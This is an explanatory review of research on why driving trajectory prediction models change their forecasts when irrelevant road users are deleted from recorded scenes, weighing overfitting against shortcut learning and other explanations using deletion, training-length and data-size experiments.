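# Does overfitting to irrelevant scene features explain why driving prediction models fail under perturbation?

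## What driving prediction models do and what the overfitting explanation claims

A driving prediction model is a machine-learning system that forecasts where road users near a vehicle, such as cars, cyclists and pedestrians, will go over the next few seconds. Researchers call these road users agents, and they call the one whose path the model forecasts the target agent. A self-driving vehicle needs these forecasts to choose its own path, because other agents may be about to move into the same space.

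The forecasts can change, sometimes badly, when researchers edit a recorded scene to remove agents that had no influence on what the target agent did. In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) hypothesize that the cause is overfitting, meaning that the models have fitted features of the training scenes that merely coincided with certain paths. Whether that is right depends partly on what "overfitting" means, because people use the word for two quite different faults.

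### The prediction task

In a self-driving vehicle, perception software turns camera and laser readings into a list of objects with positions, the prediction model forecasts the objects' paths, and a planner uses those forecasts to choose the vehicle's own path. Wang, Lavoie and colleagues (2025) treat this arrangement as typical in *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*, though some newer designs merge the stages.

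The Waymo Open Motion Dataset is an example of the data a model receives. Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving*. They built it from more than 100,000 20-second segments recorded in six US cities. Because most driving is straight and at a steady speed, they searched for segments with interactions such as merges, lane changes and unprotected turns. They then cut the segments into 9.1-second scenes with ten readings a second. Each reading gives an agent's position, size, heading and velocity, and flags whether the sensors had a valid measurement. The map uses lines and polygons to represent lane centres, lane boundaries, road edges, stop signs, crosswalks and speed bumps. The data also include the state of the traffic signals and which lanes they control. Many scenes are crowded, with more than 32 agents in 46%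 of them and more than 64 in 11%.

In Waymo's *Motion Prediction* challenge, a public competition on this dataset, a model receives one second of tracks and the map and must predict the positions of up to eight agents for the next eight seconds. For each target agent, it must output six candidate paths, each with a likelihood, according to *MotionLM* (2023), a paper on one such model. The challenge requires several paths because one second of history often leaves a driver's intention unclear. Wang and colleagues point out that a model limited to one answer tends to average over the possibilities, and the average of a right turn and going straight is a path that nobody would drive.

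A simple planner treats the candidate paths as moving obstacles and applies explicit rules for avoiding collisions and keeping to the lane. More elaborate planners generate many possible paths for their own vehicle, predict how the other agents would respond to each, and pick the best. Both depend on the whole set of candidates. They cannot plan for a driver's turn if the set leaves it out, and they have to allow for hazards that will never arise if the set is full of implausible manoeuvres.

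### Measuring error with minADE

The usual measure of accuracy is the minimum average displacement error, or minADE: the average distance in metres between the true path and the closest of the model's candidates. For one target agent it is

$$\text{minADE} = \min_{k}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert s_t - \hat{s}_t^{\,k} \rVert$$

where $s_t$ is the agent's true position at time step $t$, $\hat{s}_t^{\,k}$ is its position in candidate path $k$, and $T$ is the number of time steps.

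In this example, a car starts at the origin and turns right, and a model outputs two candidate paths, a right turn (A) and straight on (B). Positions are in metres, with rightward distance first and forward distance second.

| Time step | True path | Candidate A | Distance of A | Candidate B | Distance of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 5) | (0, 5) | 0 | (0, 3) | 2 |
| 2 | (3, 9) | (3, 8) | 1 | (0, 9) | 3 |
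| 3 | (8, 9) | (6, 9) | 2 | (0, 15) | 10 |
| Average | | | 1 | | 5 |

The minADE is the smaller average, 1 metre. It does not depend on the likelihoods, so it would be the same if the model had given the turn a 5% chance. Suppose that deleting a few irrelevant cars makes the model replace the turn with a copy of B, the path straight on. The minADE rises to 5 metres, although the driver's actual path has not changed. A deletion can also lower the minADE by making the model predict a path close to the driver's that it had previously missed.

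Prediction errors in metres are not directly comparable between the Waymo data and nuScenes, a smaller public dataset, because the two benchmarks average over different spans of time. Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026) note in *Super Agents and Confounders* that Waymo scores combine several horizons, such as 3, 5 and 8 seconds, while nuScenes scores use a single horizon of 6 seconds. Hagenus, Mathiesen and colleagues (2024) also observe in their survey, *Robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles*, that a large displacement error need not have any practical consequence, such as a collision.

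### Memorised patterns and shortcuts

Developers train a prediction model by adjusting its parameters to reduce its error on a set of training scenes, then check it on validation scenes they held back. Ettinger and colleagues used 70% of their scenes for training, 15% for validation and 15% for a final test. Early in training, the error usually falls on both the training and validation sets. Overfitting begins when the model fits the training scenes so closely that its error on new scenes from the same source starts to rise.

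A spurious feature is an input that correlates with the target agent's path in the training data without influencing it. Wang and colleagues give the example of a red light, which makes a driver stop and the cars around him slow down. The other cars' braking correlates with his but doesn't cause it. A model that relied on their braking would predict well when the same light governs all the cars, but badly when the others slow for a reason that doesn't affect him.

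A model can learn a spurious feature by chance. Suppose that in four training scenes, nine cars are parked in much the same arrangement in a car park two streets away, and the target agent turns right each time, though the two facts are unrelated. If one driver in four turns right at junctions of that kind, the chance of four right turns in a row is 1 in 256. A dataset with ten thousand distinguishable background arrangements, each occurring four times, would then contain about forty such runs. A model with enough parameters can lower its training error by learning to predict right turns from those arrangements. A relation like this, present by chance in one training sample, is a memorised pattern.

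Parked cars can also carry real information, even when they are well clear of the driver's lane and he doesn't have to steer around them. People park at the edge of the road, so a row of parked cars marks the kerb in nearly every city scene, and a model can infer the limit of the drivable area from the row instead of from the map. This is a shortcut because the relation holds across the whole dataset, but the driver would have followed the same road if the cars had not been there.

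Because ordinary validation scenes come from the same cities and recording process as the training scenes, they expose the memorised pattern. In new scenes with the nine cars, drivers turn right one time in four, so a model that always predicts a right turn will be wrong in three scenes out of four. The increase in minADE may be smaller than this suggests, because a model with six candidate paths can add a right turn and still keep the straight path among them. But the error still rises in the validation results that developers check.

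The same check also fails to detect the kerb shortcut, because validation streets have rows of parked cars too. A model that uses the row of cars scores about as well as one that uses the map. The error on the few validation scenes without parked cars might reveal the shortcut, but those scenes barely change the average over the whole set.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, made this distinction for deep learning in general. In their terms, overfitting features work on the training data but fail on a test set from the same distribution, while shortcut features pass that test but fail on data that differ systematically. Their example was a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network learned where the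 shapes were and ignored what they looked like, so it did no better than guessing on images that broke this arrangement. Tests on new images with the same arrangement could not reveal the problem, because the network did very well on them.

The two faults also need different remedies. Adding training scenes from the same cities removes coincidental patterns that a model could memorise. If each background arrangement appears in forty scenes instead of four, it is practically impossible for all of them to be right turns by chance. But extra scenes don't remove a shortcut that also works in those scenes, and Geirhos and colleagues observe that even very large datasets usually contain many opportunities for shortcuts. Stopping training before validation error starts to rise should also limit memorisation, but it gives no obvious protection against a shortcut, which may have been helping to lower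 validation error all along.

The distinction between the two faults is less sharp in practice than in the definitions, because it depends on what counts as the same source. A model trained and validated only in Phoenix could rely on a local parking habit without anyone noticing, whereas validation scenes from San Francisco would reveal this. The two faults can also combine. In one simple classification setup, *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024) reports that a model generalised despite a spurious feature as long as it could not memorise individual examples, but failed to do so once it could.

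### What researchers mean by robustness

A distribution shift is a difference between the scenes a model was trained on and those it meets later. Wang and colleagues classify these shifts by whether the change is in the inputs, the outcomes or the relation between the two. A perturbation is a change that researchers deliberately make to an input scene, such as deleting agents, adding noise to their positions or bending the road. Deleting an agent that had no influence on the target is an especially clean perturbation because it changes the input but not the correct answer.

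Hagenus and colleagues found 17 papers that directly address robustness in trajectory prediction, and report that perturbing the data is the most common way to study it. They define a robust model as one that gives consistent outputs when its input changes slightly, does not rely on spurious features (among which they count sensor noise), and does not overfit. They define overfitting as "learned patterns that fail to generalize to new environments" and cite Roelofs and colleagues, who had used almost the same words to define spurious features. This confuses a model that relies on spurious features, which fails when the environment changes, with one that overfits in the strict sense, which already does worse on unseen data from the same environment. Hagenus and colleagues recommend checking for overfitting by splitting the data into training and test sets. This can detect memorised patterns,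 but it would miss most of what their definition describes unless the test data came from a new environment.

### Three links and three rivals

The overfitting explanation has the same ambiguity. Roelofs and colleagues identified overfitted models by their rising validation error, which points to memorised patterns. But their example of a spurious feature, the number of parked cars in a faraway parking lot, could be either a memorised pattern or a shortcut. They presented the explanation tentatively, as one of four hypotheses with "initial supporting evidence". Later papers have sometimes been less cautious. For example, Jost and colleagues summarise the 2022 study as having found that models are highly sensitive to irrelevant agents "due to spurious correlations", which treats the hypothesised cause as part of the finding.

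The overfitting explanation makes three linked claims, each of which could be false while the others are true. In this explanation, an agent is causal if its presence influences what the target agent does, and non-causal otherwise.

1. Prediction models use non-causal agents.
2. Models that overfit use them more than models that do not.
3. This use causes the errors that follow a deletion, and the mere strangeness of the altered scene does not.

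Researchers can test link 1 by deleting agents and comparing the forecasts, or by estimating how much each agent contributes to a forecast. Finding that an agent affects the forecast does not by itself prove a fault. For example, if a lorry hides the traffic light, cars braking in the next lane are good evidence that the light is red, and a sensible forecaster would use that evidence.

Link 2 makes this specifically an overfitting explanation. A fair test needs models that differ in little except how far they overfit, such as the same model early and late in training. If memorised patterns cause the failures, dependence on non-causal agents should grow as validation error rises. The dependence could be just as strong in the model with the best validation score if the cause is shortcuts.

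Link 3 is the hardest to establish because a deletion both removes information the model may have relied on and produces a scene that may be unlike anything in the training data. A model that learned nothing in particular from forty background cars might still predict poorly when all forty disappear, because it has rarely had to forecast from such an empty scene. To separate the two effects, an experiment has to either break the correlation while keeping the scene ordinary, for example by replacing the parked cars with others in a different arrangement, or make the scene strange while leaving the correlation intact.

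Roelofs and colleagues themselves named three rival explanations. Models may fail when agents are deleted because scenes with few agents are rare in the training data. A model may infer the drivable area from the agents on the road instead of from the map, and get it wrong when they are gone. Or the set of manoeuvres covered by a model's candidate paths may be unstable, so that deleting agents removes the one the driver actually made.

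These rivals conflict with different parts of the overfitting explanation. The appeal to unfamiliar scenes is incompatible with link 3. Reading the road layout from other agents is consistent with links 1 and 3 but doesn't require overfitting, since it is the same thing as the kerb shortcut. If it were the main cause, link 2 would be wrong. Unstable choice among manoeuvres is compatible with any of the others and could magnify their effects. In the worked example, losing a single candidate raised the error from 1 metre to 5, and the increase would have been the same whatever had made the model drop that candidate.

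## Experiments that delete irrelevant road users from recorded scenes

Deleting agents from a recorded scene is the most direct test of whether a model uses them. Identifying which agents were irrelevant is hard, because the recording doesn't show what the driver would have done without them.

Roelofs and colleagues asked people to judge which road users were relevant in the Waymo data, and other groups were still using the resulting labels in 2026. The study also appeared at ICRA, a robotics conference, in 2024 under a shorter title with Sun as first author, so later papers cite it under either name.

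### How people chose the causal agents

The labellers watched 20-second recordings from the validation set in a web viewer that let them scroll back and forth and switch between a 3D view of the road and the camera images. They labelled as causal every car, cyclist and pedestrian whose presence would influence a human driver in the recording car's place. This included road users who would influence the driver only because of what they seemed likely to do. For example, if a driver would slow down because a pedestrian seemed about to step out, the pedestrian was causal even if he stayed on the pavement.

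Five people labelled each scene, and Roelofs and colleagues treated an agent as causal if any of them listed it. They chose this inclusive rule because deleting an agent that mattered would spoil the test, while keeping one that didn't would only weaken it a little. All five labellers agreed on most of the causal agents, but 24% were listed by only one. Some irrelevant agents are also kept because the labels cover 20 seconds of recording, while models receive scenes of 9.1 seconds. An agent that mattered only near the end of the recording still counts as causal in a scene cut from the beginning.

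Even under this rule, only 13% of agents were causal on average, and the share was below 30% in 93% of scenes. Causal agents were on average 28.4 metres from the recording car, compared with 49.4 metres for all agents. Cyclists were the most likely to be causal, which the researchers attributed to cyclists sharing the road with cars but not keeping to lanes as cars do.

The labels leave out some indirect influence. If the recording car was at the back of a queue, the labellers were supposed to name only the car directly in front, even though braking by the first car would eventually affect the driver too. Some "non-causal" agents therefore did have influence, so a model whose predictions change when they are deleted is not always making a mistake. It is hard to tell from recordings how often this happens, but researchers can check in simulations where they know each agent's true influence.

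The labels also apply only to the recording car, because the cameras and laser sensors captured the scene from its position. The results, from about 38,000 scenes, therefore cover only forecasts of that car's path, while a planner needs forecasts of other road users' paths.

### Four kinds of deletion

Roelofs and colleagues made four altered copies of the scenes. In each copy they deleted one of the following:

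- all non-causal agents;
- randomly chosen non-causal agents, equal in number to the scene's causal agents;
- all causal agents;
- all static agents, meaning those that moved no more than about 10 centimetres during the scene, such as parked cars. A few of these were causal.

The researchers deleted an agent by marking its measurements as invalid at every time step, and left the map and traffic signals in place. This works only if the model ignores invalid measurements, since otherwise the deleted agent's leftover numbers could still affect the model's predictions. The researchers checked this for every model they tested, and they ask anyone who uses the altered scenes to do the same in the notes to Google Research's *CausalAgents* repository.

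Let $f$ be the true relation between a scene $X$ and the driver's path, and let $\hat{f}$ be the model. The researchers call a change $\Delta X$ non-causal if $f(X + \Delta X) = f(X)$, and they call the model robust if $\hat{f}(X + \Delta X) = \hat{f}(X)$ for every such change. A model therefore fails if a non-causal change alters its forecast at all, even if the new forecast is more accurate.

They tested six models built on three designs: MultiPath++, Scene Transformer and Pathformer (which parts of the paper call Wayformer). One version of each design predicted only the recording car. The other three models, MultiPath++-All and two forms of Scene Transformer-All, learned to predict every agent. The marginal form of Scene Transformer-All forecasts each agent separately, while the joint form forecasts combinations of paths for all the agents together.

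### Why 25 to 38% is not a loss of accuracy

Many forecasts became more accurate after a deletion. In an ordinary average these gains would cancel out losses elsewhere and hide how much the forecasts had moved, so Roelofs and colleagues ignored the direction of each change. Their measure, the absolute change, is

$$\text{Abs}(\Delta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| m'_i - m_i \right|$$

where $m_i$ is the minADE in scene $i$ as recorded, $m'_i$ is the minADE after the deletion, and $n$ is the number of scenes. Dividing Abs(Δ) by the average original minADE gives the relative sensitivity.

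The study's best-known result is that deleting all non-causal agents produced a 25–38% relative change in minADE. This measure counts improvements as well as losses in accuracy, so a model can have a relative sensitivity of 37.5% without becoming less accurate on average. For example, if a model's minADE is 0.4 metres in each of four scenes, and a deletion changes the values to 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the average is still 0.4. The individual changes are 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 metres, so Abs(Δ) is 0.15 metres, which is 37.5% of 0.4.

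The actual results were close to this. The table shows what happened when the researchers deleted all non-causal agents, with the net rise calculated from the two averages.

| Model | Original minADE (m) | minADE after deletion (m) | Net rise | Abs(Δ) (m) | Relative sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPath++ | 0.376 | 0.395 | 5% | 0.141 | 37.5% |
| Scene Transformer | 0.250 | 0.265 | 6% | 0.067 | 26.8% |
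| Pathformer | 0.393 | 0.406 | 3% | 0.101 | 25.7% |
| MultiPath++-All | 0.900 | 0.945 | 5% | 0.226 | 25.1% |
| Scene Transformer-All, joint | 0.493 | 0.504 | 2% | 0.170 | 34.5% |
| Scene Transformer-All, marginal | 0.305 | 0.328 | 8% | 0.081 | 26.6% |

Accuracy fell by 2 to 8%. For MultiPath++, the increases in error come to 0.080 metres per scene when averaged over all scenes, and the decreases come to 0.061 metres. The difference is the net rise of 0.019 metres, and the sum is the mean absolute change, Abs(Δ), of 0.141 metres. Error fell in 43.0% of the scenes. If it stayed exactly the same in hardly any scenes, then the average change was about 14 centimetres in either direction, and the net loss arose mainly because error rose in somewhat more scenes than it fell.

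Results on other metrics were similar. The miss rate of MultiPath++, the share of cases in which none of its predicted paths ends close enough to the true one, rose from 6.4% to 6.7%. Its mean average precision, which also accounts for the likelihood it assigns to each path, fell from 0.554 to 0.524.

Abs(Δ) is the better measure of whether models respond to non-causal agents at all (link 1 of the overfitting explanation), because a forecast that improves when a parked car is deleted still depended on that car. The net rise is the better measure of how much worse the forecasts became. Neither average shows the rare large changes in error that probably matter most for safety. The minADE changed by less than 0.1 metres in most scenes, but in rare cases it changed by more than a metre, and sometimes by as much as 8 metres.

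Relative sensitivity is also a poor way to rank models because it depends on their original accuracy. MultiPath++-All has the lowest percentage in the table and the highest Abs(Δ). Its forecasts moved more than three times as far as Scene Transformer's, but its original error was so large that this movement is a small percentage of it.

Another problem with minADE is that it compares the forecasts only with the path the driver took, when he could reasonably have taken others. Roelofs and colleagues therefore also compared the forecasts from before each deletion directly with those from after it. In one comparison they drew both sets of six paths on a grid of half-metre squares and divided the number of squares that both sets crossed by the number that at least one set crossed. By this measure too, deleting all the non-causal agents changed the forecasts much more than deleting a few of them.

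Another comparison measured the distance between the most similar pair of paths from the two sets. When all non-causal agents were deleted, this distance averaged 1 to 16 centimetres, depending on the model. So at least one candidate path tended to stay almost unchanged.

### Deleting a few agents or nearly all of them

If models fail only because they have rarely seen sparse scenes, it should matter how many agents are deleted, not which ones. Deleting the causal agents and, separately, an equal number of non-causal agents partly tests this. In a scene with 40 other agents, of which 5 are causal, deleting either the 5 causal agents or 5 random non-causal agents leaves 35. Deleting all the non-causal agents leaves 5.

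The table gives averages over the six models, except in the last column, which covers only MultiPath++. The net changes are calculated from the results for the individual models.

| Deleted agents | Abs(Δ) (m) | Net change in minADE (m) | Scenes in which the error of MultiPath++ fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 0.145 | +0.042 | 42.7% |
| All non-causal | 0.131 | +0.021 | 43.0% |
| Equal number of non-causal | 0.051 | +0.003 | 49.6% |
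| Static | 0.089 | about 0 | 51.0% |

When equal numbers of agents are deleted, removing causal agents changes the minADE almost three times as much as removing non-causal agents, and the gap in the net change is wider still. Without matching the numbers, the Abs(Δ) is similar, at 0.145 metres for causal agents and 0.131 for non-causal agents, because there are far more non-causal agents to delete. The models were clearly responding to something about the agents themselves, and not only to how many were left. Distance may explain part of the difference, because the causal agents were closer to the recording car and the random choice of non-causal agents did not allow for this. The models generally reacted less when the nearest deleted agent was farther away.

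(Reacting to the loss of a causal agent is not a fault. If the slow car in front disappears, a good model should predict that the driver speeds up. The recorded path still shows him stuck behind it, so the minADE goes up because the model got it right.)

The equal-number deletion is also evidence that sparse scenes don't explain all of the sensitivity. Nearly half of Waymo scenes have more than 32 agents, so a scene with 35 is ordinary. Removing a handful of irrelevant agents from scenes like this still changed the minADE by 8 to 16% of its original value, depending on the model.

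After the equal-number deletion, the average error rose by 1% or less in all six models. Accuracy losses of 2 to 8% appeared only when the researchers deleted every non-causal agent. The models were also more sensitive in scenes where a larger share of the agents had been deleted. Roelofs and colleagues offer this as evidence that sparse scenes are unfamiliar to the models, but it fits reliance on irrelevant agents about equally well, so deletion alone cannot separate the two explanations. If a model uses parked cars to locate the kerb, it can still do so when 5 cars out of 35 are missing, but not when they are all gone.

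The net changes also bear on whether the models rely on memorised patterns or shortcuts, although Roelofs and colleagues do not use them this way. Since only shortcuts help in validation scenes, deleting the agents behind a shortcut should raise the average error there, while deleting those behind a memorised pattern should leave it unchanged or reduce it. The equal-number deletion changed many forecasts but barely reduced accuracy, which looks more like the removal of memorised patterns. The same result could equally come from shortcuts that still work after a few cars are deleted, or from models whose forecasts shift arbitrarily with any change in input. The larger loss of accuracy when all non-causal agents are deleted is consistent with shortcuts, but the unfamiliarity of the resulting scenes would also raise the error.

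Deleting static agents had opposite effects in different designs. All three Scene Transformer models became more accurate, with the joint version's error falling from 0.493 to 0.462 metres. On balance, static agents had been making these models' forecasts worse, which would be unexpected if the models mainly used parked cars as a helpful guide to the road. The two MultiPath++ models and Pathformer became 2 to 3% less accurate, so they may have been getting some useful information from the same cars. It seems quite possible that no single explanation holds for all the designs.

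Scene Transformer also tended to be more sensitive than Pathformer to the deletion of distant agents. Roelofs and colleagues suggest that this is because it uses one coordinate system for the whole scene, while the other two designs measure positions from the target agent. Distant agents would therefore enter Scene Transformer as large numbers. If they are right, some of its sensitivity comes from the input format and has little to do with patterns in the training data.

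Sensitivity also rose with the recording car's speed. This is expected under any of the explanations, because a faster car travels farther in eight seconds, so the same proportional error in its speed produces a larger error in metres.

### What the largest failures looked like

Roelofs and colleagues looked through the scenes where deleting non-causal agents changed the forecasts most, and found three recurring kinds of failure.

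In one case, on a straight road, MultiPath++ produced sensible paths for the recorded scene, but after the deletion some of its candidate paths turned right in the middle of the road, where there was nowhere to turn. Every model received a detailed map, so MultiPath++ still had the information needed to rule out these paths. This is the main evidence for the idea that models infer the drivable area from other agents. On this account, MultiPath++ had used the cars lining the road to infer where the road was, and it lost that cue when they were deleted. The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, since a model might also produce paths that leave the road simply because the emptied scene was unfamiliar.

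Another kind of failure was a missed manoeuvre. In one scene where the recording car turned right, Scene Transformer included the turn among its candidates for the recorded scene but not after the deletion, when its minADE was 4.17 metres. The researchers connect such cases to how these models are trained. Training rewards a model for having one candidate close to the true path but does not require it to cover every plausible manoeuvre. The model may use several of its six candidates for the same manoeuvre at different speeds, leaving only one path, or none, for a turn.

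Roelofs and colleagues attribute some of the largest failures to spurious correlations that change which manoeuvres the model predicts. If they are right, the unstable choice of manoeuvres is hardly a rival to the overfitting explanation.

In the remaining kind of failure, the model predicted that the recording car would slow down for no apparent reason, even though the road ahead had become emptier. The example came from a MultiPath++ model trained well past the point where it began to overfit.

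The researchers also describe a scene in which deleting the non-causal agents improved the forecast. The recording car drove straight on, but Scene Transformer had left that path out of its candidates, possibly because of a non-causal agent in front of the car. After the deletion, the model included the correct path, but another candidate became a right turn far too wide for a human driver. The researchers suspect that the model had been using the stationary cars on the crossing road to infer where the road was, so the deletion may also have removed useful information.

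These examples show that each kind of failure occurs, but not how common it is. They come from the extreme end of the results, and Roelofs and colleagues do not count how many of the large failures belong to each kind. The explanations are also judgements based on looking at the forecasts. Nobody tested, for instance, whether putting a few parked cars back along the straight road would stop the impossible right turns.

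### Newer models and the same labels

Jost and colleagues repeated two of the deletions with two newer models, MTR and EDA. They trained each model five times on 20% of the Waymo data, from different random starting points, and averaged the results. For MTR, the relative sensitivity was 61.7% when they deleted causal agents and 12.7% when they deleted non-causal ones. For EDA, the figures were 72.7% and 17.0%.

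In the 2022 results, deleting the causal agents changed the minADE at most 1.2 times as much as deleting the non-causal ones in any of the six models. In MTR and EDA, it changed the minADE between four and five times as much. Jost and colleagues did not test deleting equal numbers of causal and non-causal agents, but this probably makes their result stronger. Causal agents are a small minority in most scenes, so the larger effect came from deleting fewer agents.

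These ratios are the safest figures to compare, because each one comes from a single model and the original minADE cancels out. By this measure, the newer models appear to depend more selectively on the agents that matter. Even this comparison is uncertain, because Jost and colleagues do not state whether they scored only the recording car, the only target with valid labels.

The drop from the earlier 25 to 38% to 12.7% for MTR and 17.0% for EDA does not show that the problem has halved, because the percentages have different denominators. MTR and EDA had an original minADE of about 0.67 and 0.65 metres, larger than that of five of the six models from 2022. If their error was similar in the labelled scenes, deleting the non-causal agents changed it by roughly 0.09 metres for MTR and 0.11 for EDA, which is within the range of 0.067 to 0.226 metres found by Roelofs and colleagues. Their response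 to causal agents was much larger than in 2022, at roughly 0.4 to 0.5 metres against no more than 0.231. The improvement in the ratio therefore seems to come mostly from a stronger response to causal agents, and much less from a weaker response to non-causal ones. The amount of training data also differed, and in 2022 models trained on less data were more sensitive.

Neither study reports a large net loss of accuracy from deleting non-causal agents. *ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) does report one, but its experiment also changes the kind of scene between training and testing. The researchers took about 45,000 Waymo scenes and set aside the 15% with the most non-causal agents. They trained models on the less crowded scenes, unmodified, and tested them on the crowded scenes with all the non-causal agents deleted. Compared with ordinary validation scenes, average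 minADE was 23% higher for Wayformer, 24% for MTR, 30% for a smaller model called AutoBot and 35% for Scene Transformer. These percentages are net increases in error, unlike those based on Abs(Δ).

Deleting agents cannot explain all of this. Navarro and colleagues also tested a simple model whose only input is the target agent's past movement. Deleting other agents does not change that input, but the model's error was still 6.5% higher in the test scenes, so the driving in those scenes must have been harder to predict. When the researchers split the scenes at random instead, the minADE of every model changed by less than 1.3%.

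Subtracting 6.5 percentage points from the other models' losses would leave 16 to 29 points, but this only roughly estimates the effect of the deletion. Crowded places may have unusual road layouts, which could worsen predictions only for models that use the map. A cleaner comparison would test the same models on the same crowded scenes with the non-causal agents left in. Navarro and colleagues also trained each model only once per experiment, so some of the differences between models may be due to chance.

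Their design makes one version of the sparse-scene explanation less likely. The models had trained on the less crowded part of the data, so a low number of agents should not have been especially unusual for them. But their training data may not have included wide avenues or large junctions with almost no traffic. A model that infers the road from the traffic would do badly in such scenes, but so might a model whose only problem is that it never trained on them.

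## Comparisons of models that overfit more with models that overfit less

Deletion experiments show that models react to irrelevant agents, but they don't show that overfitting is the reason. If it is, models that overfit more should react more, which is link 2 of the explanation. Roelofs and colleagues report that models whose minADE had started to rise on the validation scenes were more sensitive to the deletion of non-causal agents, but the evidence they show is from one model in one scene.

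### One model at two points in training

The researchers trained a MultiPath++ model for 1 million iterations, each of which adjusts the parameters slightly to fit a small batch of training scenes. The model began to overfit at 210,000 iterations. They tested the checkpoints, or saved versions of the model, from 210,000 and 1 million iterations on the same scene with and without its non-causal agents. Without those agents, the later checkpoint's most likely path had the recording car slowing down needlessly. The earlier checkpoint did not make this mistake.

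Overfitting would explain the difference, but so would chance. The researchers had labels for the validation scenes and had already calculated Abs(Δ) for six models, but they don't report it for each checkpoint, which would have shown whether sensitivity rose in general. They also found the scene while looking through the cases where deletion had changed the forecasts most. If the two checkpoints were equally sensitive on average but failed in different scenes, the earlier one would usually do better in a scene chosen because the later one failed there.

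The minADE may not have risen in this scene. The example shows only each checkpoint's most likely path, whereas the minADE depends on the closest of six paths. If one of the later checkpoint's other five paths was still at normal speed, its minADE may hardly have changed. The extra training might only have changed which path the model ranked first.

Repeated training runs would also have helped. When Jost and colleagues trained MTR and EDA five times each, the relative sensitivity to deleting non-causal agents had a standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points for MTR and 0.4 for EDA, so averages over many scenes were fairly stable from run to run. The effects of individual agents were not stable. An agent that helped one model's forecast often did not help another's, even when the models differed only in their random starting point. A single scene from a single run is therefore a poor guide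 to a model's sensitivity, and averaging over the labelled scenes would have been much better.

Even a reliable rise in average sensitivity between the two checkpoints would not show that overfitting caused it. The later checkpoint had trained for almost five times as long, and long training can have other effects. Sensitivity might grow steadily from the first iterations, for instance because the model gradually learns to use more of its input. It would then be higher at 1 million iterations than at 210,000 whether or not the model had overfitted in between.

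Checkpoints from before 210,000 iterations could help show whether memorised patterns or shortcuts increase sensitivity. Sensitivity should rise mostly after the validation error stops falling if memorised patterns are the cause, but should already be rising before then if shortcuts are.

### A newer test of training length

Nobody appears to have published a plot of overfitting against sensitivity for driving prediction models. The closest newer test is in *Robustness of LLM-enabled vehicle trajectory prediction under data security threats* (Wang and Liu, 2025), which used the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a language model from Meta. The model is given a written description of a motorway scene, including the speeds and distances of up to eight neighbouring vehicles. It predicts where the target vehicle will be over the next four seconds and whether that vehicle will change lane.

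The researchers adapted the model to this task with 100,000 samples from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. They stopped training one version after 4,500 iterations and another after 7,000. To attack a forecast, they searched for the one feature of one neighbouring vehicle, such as its speed, that worsened the forecast most when they changed it by up to 10%.

The table compares the two versions. The F1 score runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a model catches more lane changes and raises fewer false alarms.

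| | 4,500 iterations | 7,000 iterations |
|---|---|---|
| Position error at 4 seconds, no attack (m) | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Position error at 4 seconds, attacked (m) | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Lane-change F1 score, no attack | 90 | 92 |
| Lane-change F1 score, attacked | 84 | 81 |

The attack raised the position error by 29% in the longer-trained version and by about 6% in the other. The longer-trained version was also slightly more accurate on unattacked validation samples, so it had not overfitted in the strict sense, and the result supports link 2 less than it first appears to. Greater sensitivity without a loss of ordinary accuracy fits shortcuts better than memorised patterns. It also fits a model that may have learned to make finer use of its neighbours' speeds, and so makes larger errors when one of those speeds is wrong.

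Wang and Liu suggest that the longer-trained version relied too heavily on precise feature values, and they recommend stopping training early. In their experiment, this trades a little accuracy for robustness. Stopping at the lowest validation error would have kept the more sensitive version.

Wang and Liu used one random seed and 1,000 validation samples, which is few for distinguishing an F1 score of 84 from one of 81. Random changes of the same size had no clear effect, so the results describe a worst case that an attacker has to search for. The attack mostly targeted features such as the speeds of the vehicles ahead and to the front left and right. Those vehicles usually do influence a driver on a motorway, so the experiment tests how much a model depends on neighbouring vehicles in general and provides little evidence about irrelevant ones.

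### Training on more scenes

Training on more data should reduce memorisation. Roelofs and colleagues trained MultiPath++-All on random subsets of the Waymo training scenes and then deleted all non-causal agents from the validation scenes. For each size below 100%, they drew three subsets and averaged the results. The mean change in the table is the difference between the two minADE columns.

| Share of training data | Original minADE (m) | minADE after deletion (m) | Mean change (m) | Abs(Δ) (m) | Relative sensitivity |
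|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.222 | 1.309 | +0.087 | 0.448 | 37.0% |
| 20% | 1.039 | 1.117 | +0.078 | 0.386 | 37.2% |
| 50% | 0.947 | 0.996 | +0.049 | 0.266 | 28.0% |
| 80% | 0.901 | 0.925 | +0.024 | 0.236 | 26.2% |
| 100% | 0.900 | 0.945 | +0.045 | 0.226 | 25.1% |

Abs(Δ) fell with each increase in data, and was half as large with ten times as much data. This is the 2022 study's best evidence for link 2, because the model's design stayed the same and the figures are averages over many scenes.

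The other columns are less regular. Doubling the data from 10% to 20% lowered Abs(Δ) only in proportion to the error, so relative sensitivity did not improve. Most of the improvement came between 20% and 50%. The mean change, which measures how much the deletion reduced accuracy, fell from 0.087 to 0.024 metres and then rose to 0.045 with the full dataset. That rise may be noise. There is only one full dataset, so its row cannot be an average over three samples like the others, and the original minADE was practically the same at 80% and 100%. But if noise can move the mean change by 0.02 metres, the smaller differences in that column mean little.

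More importantly, the experiment changed more than the amount of overfitting. The Waymo dataset has about 487,000 training scenes. If, say, one in a hundred has very few agents, a 10% subset contains about 490 such scenes and the full set about 4,900. A model trained on the full set therefore gets ten times as many examples of nearly empty roads, which is the kind of scene it must forecast after the deletion. The sparse-scene explanation thus predicts the same improvement as the overfitting explanation. The idea that models infer the road from the traffic also predicts it, if a model needs many examples to learn to use the map properly.

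Researchers could separate these effects by adding crowded scenes while holding the number of sparse ones constant. Roelofs and colleagues report the data-size results only for deleting all non-causal agents. Researchers could also repeat that test with the equal-number deletion, which leaves most scenes with an ordinary number of agents, so an improvement would be hard to attribute to training on sparse scenes.

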